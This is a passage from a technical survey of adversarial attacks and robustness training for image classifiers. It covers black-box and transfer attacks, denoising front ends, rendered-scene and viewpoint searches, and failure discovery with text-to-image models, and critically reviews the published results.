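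Square Attack, which Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues published in 2019, doesn't estimate a gradient at all. For an ℓ∞ budget it runs like this:

1. Cover the image with vertical stripes, shifting each colour channel in each stripe by +ε or −ε at random.
2. Pick a square at a random position and give each colour channel inside it a new shift of +ε or −ε.
3. Query the classifier. Keep the new square if it made the correct class less likely to win, and otherwise undo it.
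4. Repeat with gradually smaller squares until the label changes or the queries run out.

Square Attack uses one query per trial and always perturbs every pixel value by the full budget. AutoAttack, the standard set of attacks for measuring robust accuracy, includes it with a limit of 5,000 queries per image. At that limit, one pass over the CIFAR-10 training set could take 250 million queries, so the attack is practical for a test set but hardly for training.

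### Searching with labels only

When a classifier returns only a label, small changes to most images leave the output exactly the same, so a finite difference is zero. HopSkipJump, an attack by Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), therefore works at the decision boundary, where small changes do alter the label. To attack a photograph of a bus, it goes through these steps:

1. Start from any image that the classifier doesn't label "bus", such as a photograph of a train.
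2. Search the straight line between the two images for the boundary, by testing the midpoint and keeping the half that contains the change of label. Ten queries locate it to within a thousandth of the line's length.
3. Add many small random changes to the image at the boundary and query each result. Average the changes, counting those that give a wrong label as positive and those that give "bus" as negative. This average points roughly away from the region labelled "bus".
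4. Take a step in that direction, then search the line back towards the original photograph for the boundary.
5. Repeat from step 3, which brings the altered image closer to the original each time.

PGD maximizes the loss within a fixed budget, whereas this search minimizes the change needed to cause an error. A trainer can stop it once the change is within ε, but the resulting image lies just across the boundary and will usually have a lower loss than one from PGD. The direction is also harder to estimate than it is with scores, because each query returns only one bit. Even at 1,000 queries per image, a pass over CIFAR-10 would take 50 million queries, and some images would need many more.

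### When a trainer would search without gradients

Anyone who can retrain an ordinary classifier has its weights and can therefore compute its gradients. For small pixel changes, the owner has no reason to treat the model as a black box, because PGD uses those gradients to find harder images with far less computation than a gradient-free search.

Some systems contain a step with no useful gradient. Suppose a traffic camera compresses each frame, a separate program cuts out the vehicle, and a classifier labels the cutout. The compression and the cutting both block the gradient, even though the owner has all the weights. Only the search for adversarial images has to go through these steps, so the trainer can still use ordinary gradients to update the classifier on the resulting cutouts. If a good smooth approximation of these steps exists, using it to generate training examples takes much less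 computation than black-box search. Black-box search on a few hundred images can then check whether attacks through the approximation miss adversarial examples.

Black-box search also works well when there are few quantities to search over, as with rotation and shift. Engstrom and colleagues tested a grid of 5 horizontal shifts, 5 vertical shifts and 31 angles, or 775 combinations per image. The grid search reduced an ordinary ImageNet network's accuracy from 76% to 31%. They also had gradients, because their implementation of rotation and shift was differentiable, but 200 steps of gradient search made a much weaker attack than the grid. The loss has many peaks of different heights as a function of angle and position, and a gradient search climbs the nearest one.

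Searching the full grid is too slow for training because it would multiply the time by 100 to 1,000. Engstrom and colleagues' worst-of-ten training needs only ten forward passes and one backward pass per image, which made training about six times slower. Their method seemed to work better than a concurrent one that fine-tuned networks on transformations found with gradients, and they attributed this to the many peaks in the loss.

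Choosing the worst of ten random poses is a crude search, but it trains the network more often on poses it mislabels. If a classifier mislabels a bus in 2 of 100 equally likely poses, as in the earlier example, ordinary random augmentation picks one of those poses 2% of the time, while the worst of ten tries finds one 18% of the time. If only one pose in 1,000 is bad, however, ten tries will find it only about 1% of the time.

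Grid search quickly becomes impractical as the number of quantities grows. *Pareto Adversarial Robustness* (2021) extended rotation and shift to a general transformation with six numbers, which also covers cropping and scaling. Five values for each number would give 15,625 combinations. A finite-difference gradient would take only 12 queries, but the search could still get stuck on a low peak, as it could with an exact gradient. Random tries, perhaps followed by a few gradient steps from the best one, are a sensible compromise.

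### Front ends for closed models

A firm that rents a classifier cannot retrain it, but can process images before sending them. A simple method from Engstrom and colleagues is to classify rotated and shifted copies of an image and take the majority vote of the predictions.

Denoised smoothing, which Salman, Sun and colleagues introduced in 2020, uses a similar vote against small pixel changes, with a trained component in front of the classifier:

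1. Make many copies of the image and add independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each.
2. Pass every copy through a denoiser, a network that tries to restore the original picture.
3. Classify the restored copies and return the most common label.

The denoiser is necessary because an ordinary classifier does badly on noisy images. The vote comes with a guarantee. If a share p of all possible noisy copies gets the correct label, no change with an ℓ2 size below

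$$\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can alter the result, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. With σ = 0.25 and p = 98%, the guarantee reaches a size of 0.51. Spread evenly over the 150,000 values of an ImageNet photograph, that is about a third of one step on the 256-step pixel scale, so the protected changes are very small. The firm also has to estimate p from samples, and a firm guarantee can take thousands of queries for each photograph.

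A good denoiser normally needs training images like those in the task. Choi, Jeong and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustification via Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, used part of a ready-made text-to-image model instead, so they needed no photographs from the task. They chose the part that enlarges small pictures, expecting it to preserve the contents of an image rather than invent new ones. They also offered an optional adaptation step, which generates reference images from the class names and fine-tunes both the denoiser and the classifier on them. Their results for a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, at an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, were:

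| Method | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy under attack | Guaranteed robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 74.4% | 5.2% | – |
| With front end, no adaptation | 73.0% | 56.2% | 47.0% |
| With front end and adaptation | 70.4% | 57.0% | 50.4% |
| Adversarial training from scratch | 55.0% | 51.0% | – |

The front end's clean accuracy is 15 to 18 points higher than that of adversarial training. Its advantage in robust accuracy is less certain. Random noise followed by a diffusion model is hard to attack, so the true robust accuracy could be well below 56.2%. The guaranteed figures don't depend on the strength of an attack, but they are slightly below the adversarially trained network's 51.0%, which is itself only an upper limit on that network's robust accuracy.

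A rented classifier can only be used with the version without adaptation, because adaptation sends gradients through the classifier even when it updates only the denoiser. Choi and colleagues leave commercial services to future work and suggest estimating those gradients from queries. Zhang, Yao and colleagues had already taken this approach in *How to Robustify Black-Box ML Models?* (2022). To train a denoiser in front of a closed classifier, they used queries to estimate how the loss changes with the denoiser's output, then updated the denoiser's weights by ordinary backpropagation. They also added an autoencoder, a pair of networks that compresses an image to a short code and restores it, so that they only had to estimate the gradient for the code. A code of 200 numbers would need 400 queries per gradient, compared with 6,144 for a CIFAR-10 image.

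Unlike adversarial training, putting a denoiser in front of a classifier slows every later prediction, because each photograph needs many passes through both. A denoiser also doesn't help with a bus in an unfamiliar pose, since it removes noise but doesn't change the pose.

### Training on examples made for other networks

In a transfer attack, the attacker collects images like those the classifier handles and trains a substitute model on them, using either known labels or labels obtained from the classifier. The attacker then runs FGSM or PGD on the substitute and submits the resulting images to the classifier. This often works because networks trained on similar data tend to make similar mistakes. The attacker may not need to query the classifier before the attack.

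Adversarial examples transferred from another network can also help a model's owner who has all its gradients. Under one-step adversarial training, a network can reduce its loss by making its own gradients misleading, but it can't change another network's gradients. Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017) based a training method on this difference in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*. They started with an Inception v3 network that had seemed robust after one-step training on ImageNet. At a budget of 16/256, one-step attacks using its own gradients produced an error rate of 26.6%, compared with 69.6% for an ordinary Inception v3. The same kind of attack computed on an undefended Inception v4 raised the error to 36.3%. Adding a small random step before computing the trained network's own gradient raised the error to 64.8%, which showed that adversarial examples were still easy to find nearby.

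Their method changes where the training examples come from:

1. Train several other networks in the ordinary way and fix their weights.
2. For each batch, choose at random either one of these networks or the network in training.
3. Use the chosen network's gradients to make one-step adversarial examples from half of the images.
4. Train on those examples and the remaining clean images.

The trainer can compute the fixed networks' gradients in advance, so a batch may cost less than in ordinary adversarial training. However, the networks needed more passes through the data, 280 instead of 187 for Inception v3. Tramèr and colleagues then tested them with attacks computed on other networks that they had kept out of training. The table gives error rates, so lower is better, and the last column shows the highest error over all the transferred attacks:

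| Network and training | Clean images | One-step attack with own gradients | Transferred attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3, ordinary | 22.0% | 69.6% | 51.2% |
| Inception v3, own examples only | 22.0% | 26.6% | 40.8% |
| Inception v3, two other networks | 23.6% | 30.0% | 34.0% |
| Inception v3, three other networks | 24.2% | 43.3% | 33.4% |
| Inception ResNet v2, ordinary | 19.6% | 50.7% | 44.4% |
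| Inception ResNet v2, own examples only | 19.8% | 21.4% | 34.5% |
| Inception ResNet v2, two other networks | 20.2% | 26.0% | 27.0% |

The method clearly reduced errors on transferred examples. Adding a third source network to Inception v3 made almost no difference, which suggests that generating attacks on networks separate from the one being trained matters more than using a variety of them. The Inception ResNet v2 version came first among 70 entries in the opening round of a 2017 competition, where attackers could not see the weights. On a test set that the organisers had deliberately made easy, it correctly classified 95.3% of the attacked images and 97.9% of the clean ones.

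Under white-box attacks that took several steps, or one step from a random start, however, the error rates were about the same as for the network trained only on its own one-step examples. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) likewise notes that the random-start attack gets around the defence. Another review, *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019), describes the transferred examples as a good approximation to the worst image for the trained network. The white-box results are hard to reconcile with this description, because a network trained on something close to the worst images should have resisted these attacks better.

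Robustness to transferred attacks is also less secure than the competition result suggests. Tramèr and colleagues' theoretical guarantee applies only to attackers not much stronger than those in training, and researchers have since developed attacks that transfer better. Keeping the weights secret may not be enough either. Tramèr and colleagues point out that an attacker who receives class scores could estimate the gradient by finite differences and then use the random-start attack.

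Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Power of Many*, did the whole search before training the classifier. They trained a generator, a network that takes an image and outputs pixel changes of at most 0.03, to raise the loss of a stand-in classifier. They never trained the stand-in, and gave it new random weights at the start of each of ten passes so that the generator could not specialise in one set of weights. They then froze the generator and used it as an augmentation step when training the real classifier. Making an adversarial example this way takes one forward pass through the generator and no gradients from the classifier being trained. Combined with random erasing, AugMix augmentation and softened labels, the method gave 92.3% clean accuracy and about 50% accuracy under PGD on CIFAR-10. Training took about 7 hours, compared with almost 11 for PGD training on the same hardware.

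These robustness figures need an independent check. In the same comparison, the PGD-trained network scored 68.0% against ten-step PGD but only 49.0% against FGSM. Ten small steps should find images at least as hard as one large step, so the PGD test was probably too weak. The paper attributes the gap to the network having trained on PGD, but Mądry and colleagues' network also trained on PGD and did worse against it than against FGSM. The paper reports no results with AutoAttack. It also reports up to 33.6% accuracy under PGD from ordinary augmentation with softened labels and no generator, which is surprisingly high for a network trained without adversarial examples.

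### Retraining on visible masks

Some studies use "black-box attack" for a change that involves no search. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) tested 36 vision models on six families of changes: random shifts in colour and brightness, two sets of semi-transparent geometric masks, objects cut out and placed on new backgrounds, common corruptions, and artistic versions of the objects. None of these depends on the model's answers, so the results measure robustness to fixed or random changes, not to an attacker who adapts. The main measure was the attack success rate, the share of correctly classified images that the model misclassifies after the change.

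Larger models resisted the attack better. A tenfold increase in model size was associated with a drop of 13.4 percentage points in the attack's success rate, and a tenfold increase in training data with a drop of 3.2 points. But the larger models had usually trained on more data, and when the researchers fitted both factors together, the drop associated with data shrank to 0.46 points. Data quality may matter more than quantity. The attack's success rate was 10.3% against the best model, DINOv2-G, which was trained on 142 million selected images. Models trained on about 155 times as many images came close but did no better.

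In the same study, the researchers fine-tuned three ResNet-50 networks for three passes through ImageNet, with a coloured geometric mask over half of the training images. This is closer to data augmentation than to adversarial training, because they did not search for the most damaging mask, but it still recovered much of the accuracy lost to masks. They trained one network on a single pattern at an opacity of 64 out of 255, then tested it on ten easily distinguished classes with a different, denser pattern at an opacity of 128. It labelled 87.2% of the images correctly, compared with 26.2% for the original network and 93.3% for six human participants, who each saw 25 images per difficulty level. Clean accuracy on the full ImageNet test fell from 80.0% to between 75% and 77%.

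The improvement carried over to masks with other numbers of sides and other spacing. For masks of 5-sided and 20-sided shapes, attack success rates stayed below 16% for all the fine-tuned networks, compared with 38.7% and 46.8% for the original. The improvement carried over less well to new colours. The network trained on one colour scheme made more errors on two others, and all three networks did worse on a scheme none of them had seen. Training on random patterns in two colour schemes gave the best results on masks that were new in both shape and colour.

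## Retraining on rendered scenes

Unlike a mask, which only hides part of a bus, a 3D renderer can show the bus from behind. A trainer with a renderer can therefore search over scene parameters instead of pixel values. A rendered scene that the classifier gets wrong is a semantic counterexample if a person would still recognise the object.

### From 3D models to training images

The procedure is a loop:

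1. Collect 3D models of the objects, and some backgrounds to put behind them.
2. Decide which scene parameters may change, and set a range for each.
3. Pick values within those ranges and render the image.
4. Label the image with the class of the 3D model. Nobody has to look at it, because the trainer knows what went into the scene.
5. Run the classifier on the images and select those it gets wrong.
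6. Mix these into the training set and retrain.
7. Search again, this time against the retrained network.

Jain and colleagues ran this loop once on 12 object classes from ShapeNet, a public collection of 3D models, and used the last step only as a test. Their scene parameters were the object's pose, the positions of its surface points, and the lighting.

The label in step 4 takes no extra work, but it is correct only if the object stays recognisable. Jain and colleagues checked this by showing 30 people 15 altered images each. The participants named the right object 98% of the time and rated the realism of the changes at 6.35 out of 10 on average. In some tasks, some changes to a scene require a new label. Agarwal and Chinchali (2022), in *Synthesizing Adversarial Visual Scenarios for Model-Based Robotic Control*, retrained vision networks for robots that plan a path from camera images.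 Changing the background doesn't change the correct path, but if a change affects where the robot should go, a separate planning program has to compute the new path.

### Sampling, black-box search and gradients

The simplest way to pick scenes is to draw every parameter at random from its range. A quasi-random sequence such as Halton's spaces the values more evenly. For a single parameter between 0 and 1, it can start with 1/2, 1/4, 3/4, 1/8 and 5/8, so that new points fill the gaps left by earlier ones. Neither method needs the classifier's output until failures are selected in step 5, so a trainer can render the whole collection before the classifier exists.

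Black-box search uses that output to decide which scenes to test next. Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020) give one example using *Scenic*, a programming language for describing scenes. They start with a probability distribution over the scene parameters and shift it each round towards values that tend to cause failures.

With white-box access and a differentiable renderer, the trainer can compute the direction exactly. The classifier gives the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, and the chain rule carries it back through the renderer R to the scene parameters φ:

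$$\nabla_\varphi L = \Big(\frac{\partial R}{\partial \varphi}\Big)^{\top}\,\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y), \qquad x = R(\varphi)$$

Here ∂R/∂φ is a table with one row per pixel value and one column per scene parameter. Each entry is the rate at which that pixel value changes with that parameter. Suppose turning a bus by one degree brightens one pixel by 0.02 and darkens another by 0.01. If the loss rises by 3 per unit of brightness at the first pixel and falls by 4 per unit at the second, the turn raises the loss by 0.02 × 3 + 0.01 × 4 = 0.10. The real calculation adds such terms over all pixels.

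The attacks from the earlier sections then work on scenes almost unchanged. For instance, Jain and colleagues repeat the FGSM step on the scene parameters, with a separate step size α for pose and for surface points:

$$\varphi^{t+1} = \varphi^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_\varphi L)$$

Most renderers can't compute ∂R/∂φ. When a bus turns slightly, a pixel on its outline can jump from yellow to the grey of the road, and the derivative is undefined at that jump. In *Beyond Pixel Norm-Balls*, Liu, Tao and colleagues (2018) made a fast differentiable renderer by ignoring these jumps. They also limited it to matt surfaces, distant light sources, and light that reaches the camera after a single bounce. Redner, which Jain and colleagues used, handles the jumps by taking extra samples along the edges of objects.

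Exact gradients save the most computation when there are many parameters. Liu and colleagues describe the lighting with 147 numbers and every shape with three coordinates for each of more than 10,000 surface points. Finite differences would take only a handful of renders per gradient for a pose, but 294 for the lighting and over 60,000 for a shape.

### Which search found the turned buses

Jain and colleagues compared three gradient searches with sampling, on VGG-16 and ResNet-50 networks whose last layers they had trained on ordinary renders. Besides repeated FGSM, they used a version of PGD and an attack by Carlini and Wagner, which looks for the smallest change that causes an error. Each gradient search took five steps. The sampling methods rendered five poses per object and, if the network got any of them wrong, kept the one with the most confident error. The table gives accuracy on the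 resulting scenes, for all 3,670 test objects and for the 127 buses among them:

| Scenes | VGG-16, all | VGG-16, buses | ResNet-50, all | ResNet-50, buses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary renders | 98.6% | 96.9% | 99.7% | 100% |
| Gradient search, Carlini–Wagner | 48.5% | 0% | 69.7% | 74.0% |
| Gradient search, repeated FGSM | 52.9% | 0% | 46.8% | 67.7% |
| Gradient search, PGD | 65.7% | 0% | 61.2% | 81.1% |
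| Five random poses, up to 43° | 58.2% | 0% | 52.0% | 68.5% |
| Five Halton poses, up to 43° | 27.4% | 0.8% | 38.3% | 62.9% |
| Five random poses, up to 17° | 83.0% | 4.0% | 74.9% | 81.8% |
| Five Halton poses, up to 17° | 75.7% | 16.5% | 79.3% | 89.7% |

Halton sampling over the wide range found more failures than any gradient search. Jain and colleagues call it inefficient because it takes five trials to get one useful scene, but their gradient searches also rendered the object about five times and had to compute gradients as well. The gradient searches could also turn the object a comparable distance, since five FGSM steps of 0.15 radians can rotate it by up to 0.75 radians, or 43°, about each axis. It is less clear why Halton poses did so much more damage than random ones from the same range. Their even spacing should help, but a gap of 31 points on VGG-16 seems too large for that alone.

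VGG-16 fails on turned buses, and finding these failures does not require gradients. Five random poses were enough to fool it on every bus in the test set, and even when the poses were kept within 17°, it got only 4% right. The buses were still recognisable to ResNet-50, which had trained on the same renders. It correctly labelled between 83% and 91% of them in the scenes that Jain and colleagues had made with gradient searches to fool VGG-16. But when the gradient searches targeted ResNet-50 itself, it recognised almost no trains or skateboards.

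Changing the pose caused most of the drop in accuracy. With the Carlini–Wagner search, changing only the pose lowered VGG-16's accuracy to 54.3%, changing only the surface points lowered it to 89.2%, and changing both lowered it to the 48.5% in the table. Changing the lighting made no difference. The ability to change surface points is the strongest reason to build a differentiable renderer, but it added little here.

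### Searching again after retraining

Jain and colleagues retrained each network separately on scenes from each of the three gradient searches. They tested the result on scenes made to fool the original network, and then on new scenes from the same kind of search against the retrained one:

| Search used for retraining and testing | VGG-16, old scenes | VGG-16, new scenes | ResNet-50, old scenes | ResNet-50, new scenes |
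|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated FGSM | 93.6% | 79.7% | 94.6% | 50.0% |
| PGD | 94.6% | 91.0% | 94.7% | 56.9% |
| Carlini–Wagner | 95.0% | 87.9% | 95.5% | 71.1% |

Retraining with repeated FGSM raised VGG-16's accuracy on the old scenes from 52.9% to 93.6%. Accuracy was 79.7% on new scenes found by searching against the retrained network. The tests on new scenes used only 232 images, so each figure is uncertain by about 5 points, which is too little to explain the 14-point drop from the old scenes. Accuracy on ordinary renders stayed at about 98%. The gains also carried over between search methods, as the same network scored 81.9% against a new Carlini–Wagner search.

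ResNet-50 did just as well on the old scenes but hardly improved on new ones. It had scored 46.8%, 61.2% and 69.7% against the three searches before retraining, and each search fooled it about as often afterward. The searches against ResNet-50 used pose steps three times as large, up to 129° in total for repeated FGSM, and may have reached poses that the training scenes hardly covered. The published ResNet-50 results also call for some caution because they repeat the VGG-16 baseline exactly, probably through a copying error.

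It's not certain that retraining fixed the errors on turned buses. Jain and colleagues give only averages over all classes after retraining, and buses make up 3.5% of the test set. A network that still missed every turned bus could score 96.5%, more than any retrained network scored on altered scenes.

Jain and colleagues also didn't retrain a network on the random or Halton scenes, or on pixel attacks, so we can't tell from their experiment whether gradient-made scenes are better training data. They did use an entropy-based score to compare how informative the scenes are. On VGG-16, the gradient-made Carlini–Wagner scenes scored 0.96, between the wide Halton scenes at 1.11 and the wide random scenes at 0.81, which is little evidence in favour of gradients.

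Their second experiment turned out worse. They altered the cars in computer-generated street scenes to fool a car detector, a network that draws a box around each car. Its mean average precision, a standard measure of detection quality, fell from 99.4% to 65.9%. Retraining with a quarter of the images replaced raised it by about 7 points on altered scenes, to 72.8%, but lowered it by about 15 points on unaltered ones, to 84.7%.

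### Turning one failure into a scenario

Wide ranges produce more failures, but many of them may never occur outside the renderer. Fremont, Kim and colleagues point out that if a trainer places 12 cars uniformly at random, some will face sideways or backwards and others will intersect. Training on such scenes takes up network capacity with images that no camera will take. In Scenic, a trainer instead writes constraints, such as requiring cars to be on the road and face within 10° of the traffic direction. The program draws random scenes and rejects those that break a constraint, which takes a few seconds per scene. Agarwal and Chinchali use a softer limit, a penalty that grows with the squared distance between the original and changed scene parameters.

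A trainer who already knows a weak spot can describe it as a scenario without searching for it. Fremont, Yue and colleagues (2019) did this in *Scenic* for a car detector trained on 5,000 images from the video game Grand Theft Auto V. They suspected that the detector struggled when one car partly hid another. On such scenes its precision, the share of its predicted boxes that were correct, was 62.8%, compared with 72.9% on ordinary scenes. They replaced 5% of the training images with scenes of overlapping cars and retrained the detector. Precision rose to 68.9% on overlapping cars and stayed about the same on ordinary scenes, at 73.1%. These are averages over eight training runs that differed by several points, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

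In another experiment, Fremont and colleagues investigated a single error, in which a detector trained on 4,000 images had marked three cars in a picture of one car seen from behind at a slight angle. They wrote variants of the scene that changed only one or two things, then tested the detector on 150 images of each. Precision was just 50.5% when only the background changed, so the background wasn't to blame. Changing the car's model and colour raised precision to 80.3%. Further variants showed that the viewing angle and the car's closeness to the camera also mattered, and that the car's model made little difference when the car was close.

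This gave them a broader scenario, any car close to the camera, which they used to replace 10% of the training images:

| Replacement images | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82.9% | 92.7% |
| Cropped, flipped and blurred copies of the failed image | 78.7% | 92.1% |
| Cars close to the camera | 87.4% | 91.6% |
| Cars close to the camera, at a shallow angle | 84.0% | 92.1% |

Recall is the share of real cars that the detector found. Training on copies of the failed image hurt performance, which Fremont and colleagues attribute to overfitting. All 400 copies showed the same car on the same street, and they replaced 400 more varied images. The narrower scenario with a fixed range of angles also helped less than the broad one, perhaps for a similar reason. For a misclassified bus, this suggests varying the make, street and light as well as the pose, even if only the pose caused the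 error.

### Viewpoints, and how many objects to train on

A trainer who has no 3D model of an object can photograph it from many sides and fit a neural network called a neural radiance field (NeRF) to the photographs. For each point in space and viewing direction, the network outputs a colour and a density. A renderer combines these values along each pixel's line of sight to produce an image from a new position.

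Ruan, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Viewpoint-Invariant Visual Recognition via Adversarial Training*, used these fields to train classifiers on difficult camera positions. Their scene parameters v are three angles and three shifts of the camera. NeRFs are differentiable, but passing gradients through a full image takes a lot of memory, so the researchers estimated the direction from queries with NES, the estimator from the previous section. They also looked for a whole distribution p of bad viewpoints for each object i instead of a single one:

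$$\min_\theta \sum_i \max_{p_i}\Big(\mathbb{E}_{v\sim p_i}\big[L(\theta,R_i(v),y_i)\big] + \lambda H(p_i)\Big)$$

The entropy H grows as the distribution spreads out, so this term keeps the search from settling on one view. Each distribution is a mixture of 15 bell curves, so it can cover several separate regions of bad viewpoints, such as a sofa seen from behind and from above.

The search takes a lot of computation even with a fast version of NeRF. Before retraining starts, it needs 50 steps of 100 renders for each of 900 training objects, or 4.5 million renders. During retraining, Ruan and colleagues updated the viewpoint distribution of only one object per class in each pass through the data, with ten steps, which takes 100,000 renders. Objects of the same class tend to have similar bad viewpoints, so half of the time they used another object's distribution. They trained on one rendered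 image for every 32 ImageNet photographs.

Their experiment includes the comparison with random scenes that Jain and colleagues left out:

| Rendered images added to training | ResNet-50, photographs | ResNet-50, adversarial viewpoints | ViT-B/16, photographs | ViT-B/16, adversarial viewpoints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 9.0% | 92.9% | 29.1% |
| Usual viewpoints | 85.8% | 19.3% | 92.8% | 46.5% |
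| Random viewpoints | 85.8% | 33.5% | 92.8% | 67.3% |
| Adversarial viewpoints, one bell curve | 85.7% | 58.8% | 92.7% | 82.0% |
| Adversarial viewpoints, 15 bell curves | 85.7% | 59.6% | 92.6% | 83.1% |

Random viewpoints helped a good deal, and adversarial viewpoints added another 26 points for ResNet-50 and 16 for ViT-B/16, a transformer network. Accuracy on ordinary images barely fell, as the photograph columns show. The mixture of 15 curves did only slightly better than a single curve in this test.

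Optimised search also has a larger advantage over random search when the network is stronger. Against an ordinary ResNet-50, random search for bad viewpoints succeeded 64% of the time, and optimised search with one bell curve succeeded 92% of the time. Against Swin-B, a transformer and a stronger network, the rates were 20% and 74%. This may explain why sampling looked so effective in the experiment with VGG-16, where failures were common.

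Each of the 100 classes had only nine training objects and one test object, so a class can look robust because its test object happens to be easy. Memorisation is also a risk. According to Ruan and colleagues, earlier adversarial training by Alcorn and colleagues made a network more robust only on objects it already knew. Ruan and colleagues got a much better result on unseen objects. Their ViT-B/16 also scored 75.5% on a new benchmark of 100,000 images, where the best ordinary model scored 29.4%, but that benchmark appears to contain the same thousand objects as their dataset, most of which the network had trained on.

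Ruan and colleagues fitted the radiance fields to pictures of synthetic 3D models rather than photographs of real objects, and took all the pictures from above the ground. A rendered view of a bus's underside would therefore be mostly guesswork. Radiance fields fitted to photographs would have the same problem with any side of the object that nobody photographed.

### From renders to photographs

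A classifier can fail on a render for reasons unrelated to its weakness on real objects, a problem called the domain gap. In *3DB* (Leclerc, Salman and colleagues, 2021), a ResNet-18 correctly classified 84% of ImageNet's bowl photographs but only 17.5% of the renders of a 3D bowl, even in an easy pose on a white background. For a mug, the figures were 42% and 13.4%. For a baseball, accuracy was higher on renders (100%) than on photographs (66%). Before searching for failures, a trainer should therefore check that the classifier recognizes each 3D model in an ordinary pose. Otherwise, the failures may only show that the 3D model looks odd.

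3DB is a framework for finding such failures, built on the free rendering program Blender. A user supplies 3D models and backgrounds, chooses the scene parameters and a way to search them, and gets a summary of where the classifier fails, but 3DB doesn't retrain the classifier. The user can change one thing at a time, which a collection of photographs doesn't allow. For example, Leclerc and colleagues noticed that the ResNet-18 did worse on mugs when their inside was visible, and suspected that it relied on coffee as a cue. For each viewpoint, they filled the mug with different mixtures of water, milk and coffee. The predicted label stayed the same for all mixtures at only 20.7% of the viewpoints, and "coffee mug" was most likely when the mug held coffee. They also found failures that needed two changes together. The network usually recognised an enlarged orange, but not in one sunlit mountain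 scene.

Leclerc and colleagues tested whether such failures also occur in real photographs. They modelled an actual room in 3D and searched through renders of household objects placed in it. For each object they chose five renders that the classifier got right and five that it got wrong, then rebuilt the scenes by hand and photographed them. The classifier's success or failure on the photograph matched the render in 85% of cases, compared with about 50% expected from guessing, since half of the chosen renders were failures. Agreement was lower for metal objects such as a hammer, perhaps because their reflections are hard to render.

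A failure found in a good renderer will often occur in photographs too. As a harder test, Liu and colleagues studied whether retraining on renders with varied lighting also repairs the failure in photographs. They trained some networks on CIFAR-100 alone and others with 100 added images that had either random or adversarial lighting. They tested the networks on 500 photographs of real oranges lit by patterns from a projector. The networks without added images got 4.6% right, those with random lighting 40.4%, and those with adversarial lighting 65.8%. This is a large improvement, but on a single kind of object, and a network that had become more likely to answer "orange" would also score higher. All three kinds of network scored about 77% on the ordinary CIFAR-100 test, which makes a strong bias toward "orange" unlikely but doesn't rule out a mild one, because each class makes up only 1% of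 that test.

Ruan and colleagues' retrained ResNet-50 gained about 50 percentage points on rendered adversarial viewpoints but much less on real images. In videos of everyday objects, its accuracy rose from 81.4% to 86.9% on cameras and from 60.2% to 63.4% on computers, but only from 76.3% to 76.7% on shoes and from 38.8% to 39.8% on chairs. On ObjectNet, a set of images with unusual viewpoints and poses, accuracy rose from 35.9% to 37.4%, compared with 36.0% after training on random renders. The gains were smaller partly because nobody chose the real images to be as hard as possible. Accuracy on mugs, for example, was 97.7% before retraining, which left little room to improve. ObjectNet left plenty of room, but the retrained network still got almost two thirds of its images wrong. None of these studies reports accuracy on photographs of turned buses.

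## Retraining on scenes from text-to-image models

A text-to-image model can generate a picture from a sentence such as "a school bus parked in the snow", whereas a renderer needs a 3D model of the bus. The text-to-image model also fills in the road and the light, but the trainer loses the renderer's exact labels and exact control of the pose. Le Coz, Ouertatani and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Exploration of Image Classifier Failures with Bayesian Optimization and Text-to-Image Models*, noticed that the viewpoint in a generated picture sometimes differed from the one in the prompt.

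### From a prompt to an image

Most current text-to-image models are diffusion models. To train one, a computer adds random noise to captioned pictures, step by step, until only noise is left, and a network learns to predict the noise in a partly noisy picture from the picture and its caption. To make a new image, the computer starts from pure noise. At each step, the network predicts the noise and the computer removes some of it. After 5 to 50 steps, depending on the settings, a clean picture remains. A language model converts the prompt into lists of numbers, called embeddings, which the diffusion network receives at every step. Many systems make two predictions per step, one with the prompt and one without, and exaggerate the difference so that the picture fits the prompt more closely. Different starting noise gives a different picture, so a single prompt can produce any number of images.

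### Finding failures by caption

Wiles, Albuquerque and Gowal (2022), in *Discovering Bugs in Vision Models using Off-the-shelf Image Generation and Captioning*, looked for failures of a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, using only black-box access. They combined two ready-made models, Imagen, which makes images from text, and Flamingo, which describes images in words:

1. Generate images from a plain prompt, such as "a realistic photograph of a fly (insect)", and measure how often the classifier gets them wrong.
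2. Collect the errors and, to save work, group them by wrong label and appearance.
3. Use the captioning model to describe each group in a few short sentences, for example that the fly is in focus and sits on a yellow flower.
4. Generate new images from this description and measure the error rate again.
5. If the rate has gone up, test each sentence separately and drop adjectives, to find a short description that still causes errors.

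A classification counted as an error only if none of the classifier's top three labels was the correct class or a close relative of it. By this lenient standard, the ResNet-50 misclassified 0.48% of generated images of flies in general and 4.11% of those showing a fly "on a flower". It mistook flies for bees 497 times as often in the flower images as in fly images in general.

That ratio is so large mainly because the classifier almost never mistook a fly for a bee in images from the plain prompt. Wiles and colleagues generated images until they had 20 such mistakes for each prompt. This took 1.4 million images with the plain prompt and 2,800 with the flower, giving error rates of 0.0014% and 0.72%. With so few mistakes, the ratio could be off by a factor of almost two, but the flower is still clearly a spurious cue. It also misled two transformer networks, though less strongly, with ratios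 of 114 and 13.5.

Finding a single failure this way takes hundreds to thousands of calls to the generator and the classifier, but a good caption lowers the number. The classifier mislabels about one in 200 fly images generated from the plain prompt, and about one in 24 when the prompt includes the flower.

Some of these failures also occur in photographs. The classifier labelled none of 30 photographs of flies from Google Image Search as bees, and two of 30 photographs of flies on flowers as bees, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In a larger and more convincing test, Wiles and colleagues downloaded up to 100 photographs per prompt for 36 other pairs of classes and ran five ResNet-50 networks on them. The networks mistook 1.1% of robins for hummingbirds, but 10.3% of flying robins. Six pairs gave errors of this kind, and the other 30 gave none with either prompt. Many failure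 rates on generated images were around 1% or 2%, so 100 photographs may have been too few to reveal such errors.

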